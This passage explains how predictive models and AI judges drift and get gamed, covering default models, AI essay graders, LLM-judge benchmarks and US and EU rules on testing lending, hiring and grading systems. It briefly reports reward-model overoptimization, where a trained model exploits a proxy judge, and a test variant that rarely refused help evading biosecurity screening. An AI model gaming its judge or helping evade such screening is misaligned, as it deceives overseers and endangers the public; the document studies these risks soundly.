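Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, doubt that loan sales are the main explanation. They studied millions of American mortgages issued between 2004 and 2016, including prime loans and loans that lenders had kept. They fitted a model to each year's loans and used it to predict defaults in each of the other years. Models also failed on loans issued after 2008, when the private market for mortgage-backed securities had almost disappeared.

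A model's predictions could be far off after only one year. A logit fitted to home-purchase loans issued in 2006 predicted 37% too few defaults among those issued in 2007. One fitted to 2007 loans predicted 363% too many among 2015 loans. Giving the models later house prices, interest rates and unemployment helped, but the 2006 model still predicted 12% too few defaults among 2007 loans. The errors were much smaller in calmer years. The logit fitted to 2012 loans predicted between 5% too many and 20% too few defaults over the next four years.

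The weights had changed. Among home buyers in 2007, borrowing the full price raised the chance of default by about 18 percentage points compared with borrowing less than 60% of it. In 2016 it raised the chance by 0.9 points. The effect had shrunk by a factor of about 20, while defaults in general had fallen by a factor of six or seven.

A random forest usually did worse than the logit in this test. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because Kiefer and Mayock added up the logit's probabilities but counted a default for the forest only when at least 70% of its trees voted for one. They had chosen that threshold using 2004 loans, so part of the forest's error may have arisen because it no longer suited later years. They also measured only whether the models predicted the right number of defaults. A model can get that number badly wrong and still rank borrowers well. Good ranking may be enough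 for a lender that accepts the safest half of its applicants, but not for one that sets interest rates from the predictions.

### How quickly bankruptcy models age

du Jardin and Séverin (2012), in *Forecasting financial failure using a Kohonen map*, collected later tests of Altman's 1968 model on the kind of firm it was built for. The original accuracy was about 95%. Five later studies found between 85% and 89%, and thirteen found less than 80%. Four of the best five had recalculated the weights, although that didn't rescue the Z-score in Oberhößel's test.

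They also ran their own experiment on small French retailers. The next table compares models two years after their data were collected, once when the economy had kept growing and once after the downturn of 2001. The hazard model and the "trajectories" method, which classifies firms by how their finances have changed over time, used six years of accounts, while the others used one.

| Method | 1998 data, tested on 2000 | 2000 data, tested on 2002 |
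|---|---|---|
| Discriminant analysis | 81.2% | 74.7% |
| Logit | 81.6% | 74.3% |
| Neural network | 81.3% | 76.3% |
| Hazard model | 81.1% | 78.8% |
| Trajectories | 81.9% | 78.7% |

Two years of growth did no harm, but the logit's accuracy fell by about seven points over two years that included a downturn. A model's age is therefore a poor guide to whether it still works. More history helped the hazard model, but the neural network's accuracy in 2002 fell to 72% when it received six years of ratios. Du Jardin and Séverin blame overfitting for the weakness of such models.

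Du Jardin and Séverin say that nobody knows how often a bankruptcy model needs refitting. They cite a view that complex models need it more often, but among the one-year models in their table, the neural network lost less accuracy than the two simpler models. Researchers have tried to stabilise models by including growth, inflation or interest rates. Du Jardin and Séverin object that this works only in hindsight, once it is clear which economic change mattered.

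### The population stability index

A lender that counts defaults over two years has to wait two years for a full answer. In the meantime, it can check whether its applicants still resemble the people in the development sample. The usual measure is the population stability index. The lender divides the scores into bands and compares the share of people expected in each band, E, with the actual share, A:

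PSI = Σ (A − E) × ln(A / E).

| Score band | Expected | Actual | A − E | ln(A / E) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 30% | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| Middle | 60% | 55% | −0.05 | −0.087 | 0.004 |
| High | 20% | 15% | −0.05 | −0.288 | 0.014 |
| **PSI** | | | | | **0.059** |

As a rule of thumb, lenders treat an index below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a serious shift. Here the index is about 0.06, which counts as stable, even though the riskiest band holds 50% more people than before. If the default rates in the three bands are 10%, 3% and 1%, the change in how people are spread across them raises the overall default rate from 4.0% to 4.8%.

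The index can also raise a false alarm. With ten bands and only 100 new applicants, chance alone produces an average value of about 0.09.

A bigger limitation is that the formula doesn't include defaults. If the default rate doubled in every band and the mix of applicants stayed the same, the lender's losses would double but the index would be zero. The subprime market had a similar problem. Borrowers' average credit score rose from 611 in 1997 to 636 in 2006, so to a lender watching the scores, customers would have seemed to be getting safer.

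Banks therefore also compare predictions with outcomes, as the Federal Reserve expects in its guidance. If a lender makes 1,000 loans with a predicted default rate of 6.1%, about 61 should default, and the number would rarely fall outside 46 to 76 by chance. The 139 defaults implied by the 2004 figures would clearly show that the prediction was too low. In practice the range should be wider, because a recession makes many borrowers default together. The lender can get an earlier but rougher warning by counting borrowers who miss one of their first few payments.

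### When the supplier replaces the evaluator

A loan-default model's weights stay the same until the lender changes them, so when the scores shift, the lender knows that the applicants have changed. A school that rents an AI evaluator over the internet can't assume this. If the pass rate rises from 60% to 70%, the pupils may have improved or the supplier may have switched models.

Different models can answer under the same name. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, even professional testers couldn't readily tell whether Anthropic's strongest class of model or a lesser one was answering as Claude Fable 5. On one benchmark, the rate of fallback to another model was 100%. A buyer who relied on such a result could have been reading a different model's score.

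The same model can also behave differently after a change to its safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests on several variants of one OpenAI model. With its external filters off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused them all. These were test versions, OpenAI knew about the change, and the variants with full safeguards had refused throughout. But an auditor who had recorded only the model's name could not have explained why the two variants gave opposite results.

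Chehbouni and colleagues ask users of LLM judges to record the version, its settings and the date they accessed it. For a proprietary judge, they also ask whether there is an open-source alternative. A school could keep a copy of an open model and run it unchanged for years, which would remove this kind of drift, but the school would miss later improvements. The cards also include questions about plans to maintain or retire judges that stay in use.

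A school that rents its evaluator can detect a change in it by having it regrade a fixed set of old essays from time to time. Suppose the evaluator passed 120 of 200 stored essays in September and 140 in January, with 24 changing from fail to pass and four from pass to fail. If the changes were random, they should be about equally common in both directions, and a split as uneven as 24 to 4 would happen less than once in 5,000 tries. The pupils can't be the cause, since the essays are the same. Teachers don't have to mark anything for this check, but the school would need human marks to tell which version was right. In Sunkavalli's audit, all five model replacements changed the severity of the marking.

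### Newer models as judges

Replacing an evaluator may not produce a better one. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests evaluators on proposals for AI safety research, where no program can check the answer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test includes only the 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers felt strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points.

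The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite in 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near the 50% expected from guessing, although both were among the best at long tasks on a computer. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, Sarah Wang (November 2026) reran the test on newer models. Two scored near chance and one scored below it.

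With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the test can't rank the models reliably. Even the best result may be partly luck. If 20 models had all been guessing independently, the top one would typically have got about 55 pairs (60%) right. A score slightly below chance could also come from guessing. The results give a buyer no reason to assume that a model that is better at other work will also be better at this, but they don't show that newer models are worse judges.

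The human standard is also limited, because it records which proposals researchers preferred, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see which were worth doing. The 77% is an estimate from separate scores. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. A commenter on the LessWrong forum version of *TASTE* objected that the people and the model both had too little to work with, since the people spent perhaps ten minutes on each proposal and the model did little written reasoning and couldn't search the web. More time might raise both the human and model figures, and might also narrow the gap between them. Baig and colleagues think future models could close it.

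### People who adapt to the score

The score itself causes some drift. Once a score is used to decide who gets money or a job, people have a reason to raise it, and the easiest way to do that may not improve what it was meant to measure.

Firms can adjust their accounts to meet a lender's conditions. *Debt covenant violation and manipulation of accruals* (DeFond and Jiambalvo, 1994) studied 94 firms that had broken a promise to their lenders, such as keeping a financial ratio above some limit. In the year before the breach, the part of their profits that hadn't yet arrived as cash was unusually high, which suggests that managers were trying to stay within the limit. This isn't proof, because firms in trouble have unusual accounts anyway. The sample also leaves out any firms that avoided a breach by adjusting their accounts.

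In the mortgage market, lenders adapted more than borrowers. *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015), the published version of the subprime study, describes lenders as having an incentive to make loans that looked good on the characteristics investors could see, even when other facts pointed to a worse borrower. The 2009 version also checked whether borrowers had pushed up their credit scores before applying. If they had, their scores should have dropped soon afterwards, especially among people with low scores, for whom the model failed most. Drops were instead more common among people with high scores.

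Job applicants change how they present themselves when they think a machine is assessing them. In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) found across 12 studies that people told to expect an AI assessor emphasised their analytical side and played down intuition and emotion. They did this because of what they believed AI values, and they may be wrong. Even so, an employer that tested its screening software on applications written for human readers would be using it on applications written for an AI assessor.

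#### Training a model against a judge

An AI developer can use a judge's scores to train another model, rewarding whatever the judge rates highly. Training can involve a huge number of attempts, so it can put far more pressure on the score than any pupil or applicant could.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large scoring model as the true standard because human ratings would have been too expensive. They trained smaller models to imitate its scores, then optimised a language model's answers against those smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

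In the simplest version, the computer writes many answers and keeps the one the small judge likes best. The gain in the true score roughly followed

gain = d × (α − β × d),

where d measures how far the selection has moved the answers from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the judge. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, and is back to zero when d reaches 5. A developer who watched only the small judge would see steady progress the whole way. The "true" standard here was itself a model, so the experiment shows how a copy and its original come apart, which may differ in detail from how a judge and human opinion do.

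Training a model against an AI judge can produce answers that exist only because the judge rewards them. Testing the judge on ordinary answers wouldn't reveal problems with how it scores these new ones, so the developer has to have people, or at least a judge that played no part in the training, assess samples of them as training proceeds.

### Does publishing the weights make gaming easier?

Someone with a copy of the judge can test as many answers as they like without the owner noticing. This is the best argument for keeping the judge secret, and it applies more to LLM judges than to default models, since rewording an answer is usually easier than changing a firm's finances.

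But secrecy prevented little of the adaptation described above. Although the formula behind American credit scores was secret, subprime lenders only needed to know which facts investors would look at. The people in the hiring studies didn't have the weights either. Anyone who can send a commercial judge enough answers can also learn by trial and error what scores well, though more slowly than with the weights.

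A public formula also helps the person checking. The hypothetical firm in the Z-score example had profits of 5% of its assets and scored 2.175, half a point below the cut-off of 2.675. To reach the cut-off, it would have to fabricate profits equal to just over a tenth of its total assets, which would triple its reported profits. This assumes the fabricated profits also add to sales and assets, and ignores tax. A lender can do the same calculation and ask why profits have tripled. If the formula were secret, the lender would have to leave that question to the formula's owner.

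Above all, a school needs to keep secret the essays it uses for testing. It can publish the rubric and the error rates without revealing them, and a model owner who fears copying can still show the weights to an auditor in confidence.

### How often to retest

None of these studies supports a fixed interval for checking a default model. The French models lasted two years in a growing economy, while a mortgage model missed more than a third of the next year's defaults when conditions turned. A lender should therefore probably check its model against outcomes at least once a year, and also when the economy turns or when pay arrangements change for the people choosing the borrowers. Kiefer and Mayock found that fitting a logit to loans from both good and bad years made it more stable, but doing the same with a random forest helped little.

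A school that rents an AI evaluator should schedule its checks more by model version than by calendar date. It should repeat its full test whenever the supplier announces a new model, and regrade its stored essays before every round of marking in case the model has changed without an announcement. It also needs some newly written, human-marked essays each year, because the stored ones can't show whether pupils have started tailoring their writing to the evaluator. Sunkavalli's audit showed that the computing is cheap, so most of the cost would be teachers' time.

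## Who is obliged to check: lenders and other users of AI

A school can largely decide for itself whether to spend teachers' time testing its AI grader. A large American bank has less freedom, because government examiners can ask how it tested the model that scores its borrowers. The rules for lenders and for other users of AI differ on who has to test a system, who may inspect it, what the person being assessed learns, and what happens after a failure. The table summarizes the main American and European rules on these points as of December 2026.

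| Rules | Who has to test | Who may inspect | What the person learns | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American guidance on bank models | Regulators expect large banks to, but don't require it | Bank examiners | Nothing | Action only if the bank breaks a law or its practices are unsafe |
| American law on credit refusals | No specific duty | Regulators and courts | The main reasons for the refusal | Damages and regulators' penalties |
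| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (duties start in December 2027) | The company that supplies the system | National authorities | That a system is in use and, on request, its role in the decision | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU data-protection law | No specific duty | Data-protection authorities and courts | How the system used their data to reach the result | Fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, and damages |
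| New York City law on hiring tools | An independent auditor, every year | The city's consumer agency | That the employer uses a tool | Fines of up to $1,500 per violation |

### American banks: guidance without penalties

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, issued SR 11-7, the standard text on checking models in American banks for the next fifteen years. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* traces it to the 2008 financial crisis. Banks had relied on complex models that failed under extreme market stress, and too few independent people had challenged them. On 17 April 2026 the two regulators and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the source of the three-part validation procedure described earlier. Bankers would recognise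 most of that procedure. In ProSight's *How SR 26-2 Changes the Model Risk Playbook*, the risk expert Kevin Oden says the new text keeps the old structure but becomes "principles-based rather than prescriptive".

The bigger changes concern which banks and models the guidance covers. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It can still cover a smaller bank that uses many complex models or does unusual business, and Charles River Associates (2026) gives the example of one that depends heavily on vendors' models for credit decisions. Even in a large bank, how much a model is checked depends on how "material" it is, meaning how much business relies on it and what it is for. The bank judges this itself, and if it decides that a model is immaterial, it may do little more than list the model, monitor its performance and watch for changes in how people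 use it.

The guidance covers a random forest that predicts default, but not a language model that reads the same loan application. The agencies left out generative AI and "agentic" AI, which can act on its own, because both are new and changing fast. Banks have to work out suitable controls for those systems from their existing practices. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on how to examine credit-scoring models and announced that the agencies would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI.

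A bank that ignores SR 26-2 faces no penalty for that alone. The Federal Reserve and its partner agencies promise that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Supervisory criticism means the findings that examiners write up and expect a bank to fix. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell lists this promise among the main changes from the 2011 text. In a footnote, the agencies keep the power to act if poor management of model risk leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe or unsound practices.

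If examiners find that a bank has never tested its default model on a hold-out sample, they can't criticise the bank simply for departing from SR 26-2. They would have to argue that lending on an untested model endangers the bank or breaks a law, which is probably harder while most of its borrowers are still repaying their loans.

Guidance can have more force than its label suggests, though. According to American Banker, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was in fact a rule. Examiners will probably keep asking how a bank tests its generative AI and who challenges the results, according to the same article. ProSight points out that a bank with more freedom to choose its methods has to be better able to defend them.

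#### The case for flexibility

Many bankers welcomed the change. The American Bankers Association thought it would make room for responsible innovation, and Charles River Associates finds that many practitioners are glad to concentrate on the models behind important decisions. According to American Banker, regulators had written the old text, SR 11-7, for statistical models that always give the same output for the same input. Banks that tried to apply it rigidly to large language models couldn't be sure what would count as compliance, which slowed even careful projects.

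Campbell (2026) reports in *Bowman* that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wants lighter regulation of low-risk uses of AI. A bank that uses a language model to tidy up internal memos has little to gain from months of validation, and a rule requiring it might lead the bank to keep using slower methods that are no safer.

This is a good argument for checking less where little can go wrong, but not where a model decides who gets a mortgage. American Banker's article says regulators were right to remove a framework that didn't fit, but that removing it without a replacement is risky. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, likewise argues that banks still have to face the risks, even if the technology moves too fast for definitive guidance.

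### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC partly filled the gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its own examiners. The title follows a recent presidential order, and "super intelligence" covers what most people call AI. The framework is mainly about generative and agentic systems, including those that help decide who gets credit.

Its main principle is that controls should depend on how much harm a system could do, how much authority it has and how closely people supervise it, rather than on how advanced it is. For example, the OCC says a simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps draft internal documents. By the same reasoning, a crude program that rejects loan applicants would need closer checking than an advanced one that summarises their files for a loan officer.

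Some of the framework's sixteen topics address problems that LLM judges also have. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), banks may need to adapt their validation to models that give varying answers or that a supplier keeps updating. They may also need to monitor both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm. Both pieces of advice would also be useful to a school that rents an AI grader.

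The OCC's framework is not enforceable, and the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Morrison Foerster's summary describes almost every measure as something a bank "may" do. But Schroeder (2026), in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, notes that banks typically comply closely with such guidance even though it isn't legally binding. Banks have a reason to prepare answers to the questions they know their examiners might ask.

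Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for tougher financial regulation, criticised the framework on 23 November. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) describes two of the group's objections about how banks run themselves. Phillip Basil, one of the group's directors, complained that the OCC had left out a basic principle of supervision, that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks. He also found the framework inconsistent on whether AI is a separate category of risk, which affects the limits banks set.

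Morrison Foerster's summary gives both objections some support. It mentions boards, but only as bodies that "may" name accountable executives and receive information. The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate risk and doesn't require banks to set a separate limit on the AI risk they accept, yet it suggests that boards may set one. The OCC could fix both problems by redrafting a few sentences, and it plans to update the framework regularly.

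Some politicians want to give supervisors more power. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that a group of attorneys general has asked Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, which spent the year leaving agentic AI out of their guidance. In Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee calls on regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, because she worries that examiners won't be able to keep up with threats from AI. If she is right, the limits on criticism could matter more than the wording of any guidance on testing.

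#### The state examiners' playbook

State agencies also examine banks, and they acted before the OCC did. On 16 September 2026 the Conference of State Bank Supervisors released a guide to help state examiners assess AI (CSBS, 2026). *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the guide provides questions to ask, documents to request and tiers of risk. The guide also covers generative AI, and *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (PYMNTS, 2026) contrasts this with the federal guidance on model risk.

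The guide could reach many lenders that SR 26-2 mostly does not cover. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, many of them far below the $30 billion threshold, and the guide also covers state-licensed nonbank financial companies. Like the OCC's framework, it offers examiners optional questions rather than tests that lenders must pass. Still, a small lender that bought a scoring model from a vendor may now have to explain to an examiner why it trusts the model.

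### What a refused borrower learns

According to NJTODAY.NEWS, Better Markets' main objection is that an AI model can turn down people who would have repaid, with no clear explanation, and that the OCC lets each bank judge whether its own AI treats borrowers fairly. Evan LeFlore, Better Markets' director of AI, doubts that a bank's processes are credible if the bank can't explain why it turned someone down.

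American law already requires lenders to explain a refusal. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and Regulation B, the federal rule that implements it, cover lenders of every size and every kind of model. A lender that refuses a consumer's completed application normally has 30 days to notify her. It must either state the specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It can't just say that she didn't meet its internal standards or reach the required score.

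The law covers firms as well as people. A company with annual revenue above $1 million gets a simpler notice but can ask for the reasons in writing. If a bank turned down the invented firm in the Z-score example mainly because of its low score, "your Z-score was 2.175" would not be an adequate answer. "Low earnings relative to assets" would come closer, if that was one of the main reasons.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes Regulation B, applied this duty to algorithms in two circulars. In 2022 it said that lenders can't use a complex model if doing so prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. In 2023 it added that ticking the nearest item on the bureau's sample form isn't enough if the true reason isn't listed. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops, for example, "purchasing history" is probably too vague.

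The circulars only interpret the law, so a later director can withdraw one without changing a lender's duty, which comes from the Act and the regulation. The bureau's 2026 changes to Regulation B leave the duty to explain refusals in place. The most important change removes claims of "disparate impact", in which a rule that a lender applies to everyone puts one group at an unjustified disadvantage. This takes away one legal reason for lenders to test their models on different groups.

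The law already requires the explanation that Better Markets wants guaranteed for every refusal made with AI, but borrowers have no one to check it. A refused applicant can see whether her notice gives a reason, but she can't tell whether it came from one of the explanation tools that did no better than chance in the FinRegLab study. Better Markets' other proposal, independent audits of lending models, would address this more directly.

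The duty to give reasons also doesn't require a lender to measure its errors. A lender's model could be wrong about half the applicants it rejects, and the lender could still tell each of them truthfully what lowered their score. An applicant can sue over a missing or false reason, or over discrimination, but not because the model was inaccurate. If she wins, she can recover her losses and, in an individual case, up to $10,000 in punitive damages.

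### The European Union: one list for lenders, employers and schools

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes as high-risk systems that judge whether a person is creditworthy, systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates, and systems that assess what pupils have learned. An essay grader and a credit-scoring system used in Germany would therefore have to meet much the same requirements.

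Most of these duties fall on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market. It has to manage risks, use suitable data, keep technical records, and make sure people can oversee the system. It must also state in the instructions how accurate the system is and which metrics it used. The employer or school that uses the system has to follow those instructions, assign competent people to supervise it, and tell applicants or pupils that the system plays a part in decisions about them.

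For these uses, the provider usually carries out the required assessment itself. National authorities can then demand the documents and test data, and in some circumstances the source code. When a lender uses the system, the authority is normally the existing bank supervisor. The Act is therefore closer to the second answer, tests and independent inspection, than to Rudin's demand for a readable model. It doesn't specify an acceptable error rate, so a provider of an essay grader could declare 80% agreement with teachers and leave schools to decide whether that is good enough.

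If a high-risk AI system contributed to a decision to refuse someone, that person can ask the system's user for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies when the decision has legal or similarly serious effects and the person thinks it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. A failed final examination would probably qualify more easily than a poor mark for homework.

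None of these duties applies yet. They were to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on this list, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The list covers the creditworthiness of people but not of companies, so a bank could use the Z-score on a manufacturer without meeting any of these requirements. The list also doesn't cover an LLM judge that compares two chatbots.

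#### Two rulings on credit scores

In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation has since 2018 restricted decisions that a computer makes entirely on its own and that seriously affect someone. Companies must have safeguards for such decisions, and may make them only if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to review it.

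In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice decided who is responsible when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. It ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In that case SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a lender had refused her a loan. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it kept the weights secret and argued that only the lender had made a decision.

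The judges worried about a gap in protection. If the lender alone were treated as making a decision, the applicant would have to ask the lender for an explanation, but the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA would have had no duty to tell her.

The same gap exists when an employer buys applicants' scores from a software company. If the employer rejects almost everyone with a low score, the software company may be making automated decisions in the Court's sense. The ruling was about credit, so another court would have to decide whether it extends to hiring, but its reasoning does not depend on there being a loan.

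A second ruling, in February 2025, dealt with what the person can find out. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually used to turn her data into that result. The explanation had to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

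The Court suggested that a company might only need to explain how much the result would have changed with different data. If the company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

Publishing the Z-score's five weights would satisfy a bankruptcy researcher, but by the ruling's standard most people would also need to know something like "if your earnings had been three times as high, you would have just reached the cut-off". A company can work that out for an opaque model too, by changing the input and running the model again. The ruling therefore gives people a right to useful answers without obliging companies to use simple models.

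### Hiring tools in the United States

New York City has one of the few American laws that make employers test screening software. Since July 2023, employers there have needed an independent audit from the past year before using a tool that substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring or promotion. They must publish a summary of the results and give candidates at least ten business days' notice.

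The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose a tool passes 400 of 1,000 men and 150 of 500 women. The rates are 40% and 30%, so the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. The employer must publish the ratio, but the law sets no minimum for it.

The audit also doesn't measure whether the tool chooses good employees. A program that picked applicants at random would do very well, with impact ratios close to 1. A lender would never accept such an audit as evidence that a default model works. The law addresses discrimination, so an employer that complies with it may still know nothing about the tool's accuracy.

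Compliance appears to have been low. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had students look for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, because an employer can decide that its software doesn't "substantially" assist its judgment and so doesn't need an audit. Outsiders can't check that decision without seeing how recruiters use the software.

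Enforcement has been weak as well. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible city agency had received only two complaints in two years. The agency had looked at 32 companies and found one that seemed not to comply, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. Relying on complaints makes little sense, since an applicant who never hears back usually doesn't know that software rejected her.

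Colorado passed a broader law in 2024. It would have required companies that use AI in important decisions, including those about jobs, loans and education, to assess their systems every year and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Legislators postponed the law and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower one that takes effect in January 2027. The new law drops the yearly assessments. It mainly requires companies to tell people that an automated system played a part in a decision, explain unfavorable decisions, and let people correct wrong data or ask for a human review.

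#### Are applicants' scores consumer reports?

In January 2026, two job applicants filed a lawsuit in California against Eightfold, which sells software that scores how well applicants match a job. They argue that these scores are "consumer reports" under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, a lending law that also covers reports employers buy about applicants.

If the courts agree, an employer would need an applicant's written permission before buying her score. It would have to give her a copy of the report before rejecting her because of it, and she could dispute mistakes. Eightfold would also have to follow reasonable procedures to make its reports as accurate as possible. That sounds close to a duty to test, but courts might apply it only to facts, such as whether she has the degree the report lists, and not to the score's prediction of how well she would work.

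The plaintiffs claim that Eightfold gathers information about applicants from outside their applications. The company denies this and says it uses data that applicants share or employers provide. The difference could matter because the law is aimed at companies that assemble information about people for others to use. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued guidance close to the plaintiffs' view in 2024 but withdrew it in 2025.

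The case against Workday relies instead on discrimination law. In 2024 the judge let it continue on the theory that Workday may have acted as the employers' agent. That theory would make a software company answerable for the applicants its product rejects, as SCHUFA is in Europe. But both suits depend on applicants discovering that a score exists and finding lawyers willing to spend years on the case.

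### Schools and AI companies

Federal education law requires evidence that a state test such as STAAR in Texas is valid and reliable, and outside experts review that evidence for the Department of Education. This may be one reason the Texas scoring engine has a detailed technical report. The requirement doesn't apply to a teacher or university that uses a chatbot to mark homework or coursework.

LLM judges inside AI companies face even less direct regulation. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious risks. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers, published in 2025, adds that evaluations should be scientifically rigorous and reproducible. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, along with a summary of the results. These rules indirectly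 cover the quality of any LLM judge used in those evaluations, but neither law requires developers to measure or publish the judge's error rate.

Regulation also depends more on how people use a model than on what the model is. Suppose a developer uses a language model to rank essays written by its own chatbots, and a software company uses the same model to grade pupils in France. From December 2027, the software company would have to state the grader's accuracy and keep records for inspectors. The developer would have no such duty, even if it relied on the rankings to choose which chatbot to release to millions of people.

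### Who pays for a mistake

Lenders tested default models long before SR 11-7 existed, and they have a financial reason to continue now that the guidance is softer. Suppose a bank makes 10,000 loans of $10,000 each and 5% default. It pays $100,000 to have the model checked, and fixing the faults it finds cuts the default rate to 4%. At Altman's estimated loss of 70% on a bad loan, the 100 avoided defaults save the bank $700,000, so it would pay for the check even if no examiner asked to see it.

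An employer's position is different, because it may lose nothing when a screening program rejects suitable applicants. Suppose it has ten posts and 1,000 applicants, 200 of whom would do the job well. One program shortlists 150 of the 200, along with 50 unsuitable people. Another shortlists only 60 of the 200, along with 20 unsuitable people. Three-quarters of the people on each shortlist are suitable, so the employer would need about 13 interviews to fill its posts with either program, even though the second wrongly rejects 90 more people.

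The employer does suffer if the program recommends people who turn out to be poor hires, so it has some reason to test for that kind of error. A school has less reason to test for either kind. If its grader fails a pupil who deserved to pass, the pupil suffers most of the harm, while the school pays for any time teachers spend checking. Finding a serious fault might also force the school to give up the grader and pay for more marking by hand.

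Lenders don't always bear the loss on a bad loan. Those that sold their subprime mortgages passed much of it on to investors. A bank also has less reason to protect applicants from wrongful refusal, because refusing a sound borrower costs it far less than making a bad loan, and it never learns of the mistake. It could therefore test its model thoroughly for bad loans and hardly check for wrongful refusals.

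Banks can usually protect their own money, but refused applicants need a legal right to find out what counted against them. This may explain why American lending law combines non-binding guidance on testing with a legal duty to give reasons. The case for a legal duty to test is stronger for job applicants and pupils, because the employer or school loses little when the evaluator wrongly rejects them.

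AI developers are somewhere in between. If an LLM judge picks the worse of two chatbots, customers may leave and the developer loses money. If the judge wrongly passes a chatbot as safe, the developer can release it sooner, and other people may suffer the harm. A developer therefore has more reason to check a judge of quality than a judge of safety, unless a regulator, an insurer or a court can make it pay when an unsafe chatbot is passed.
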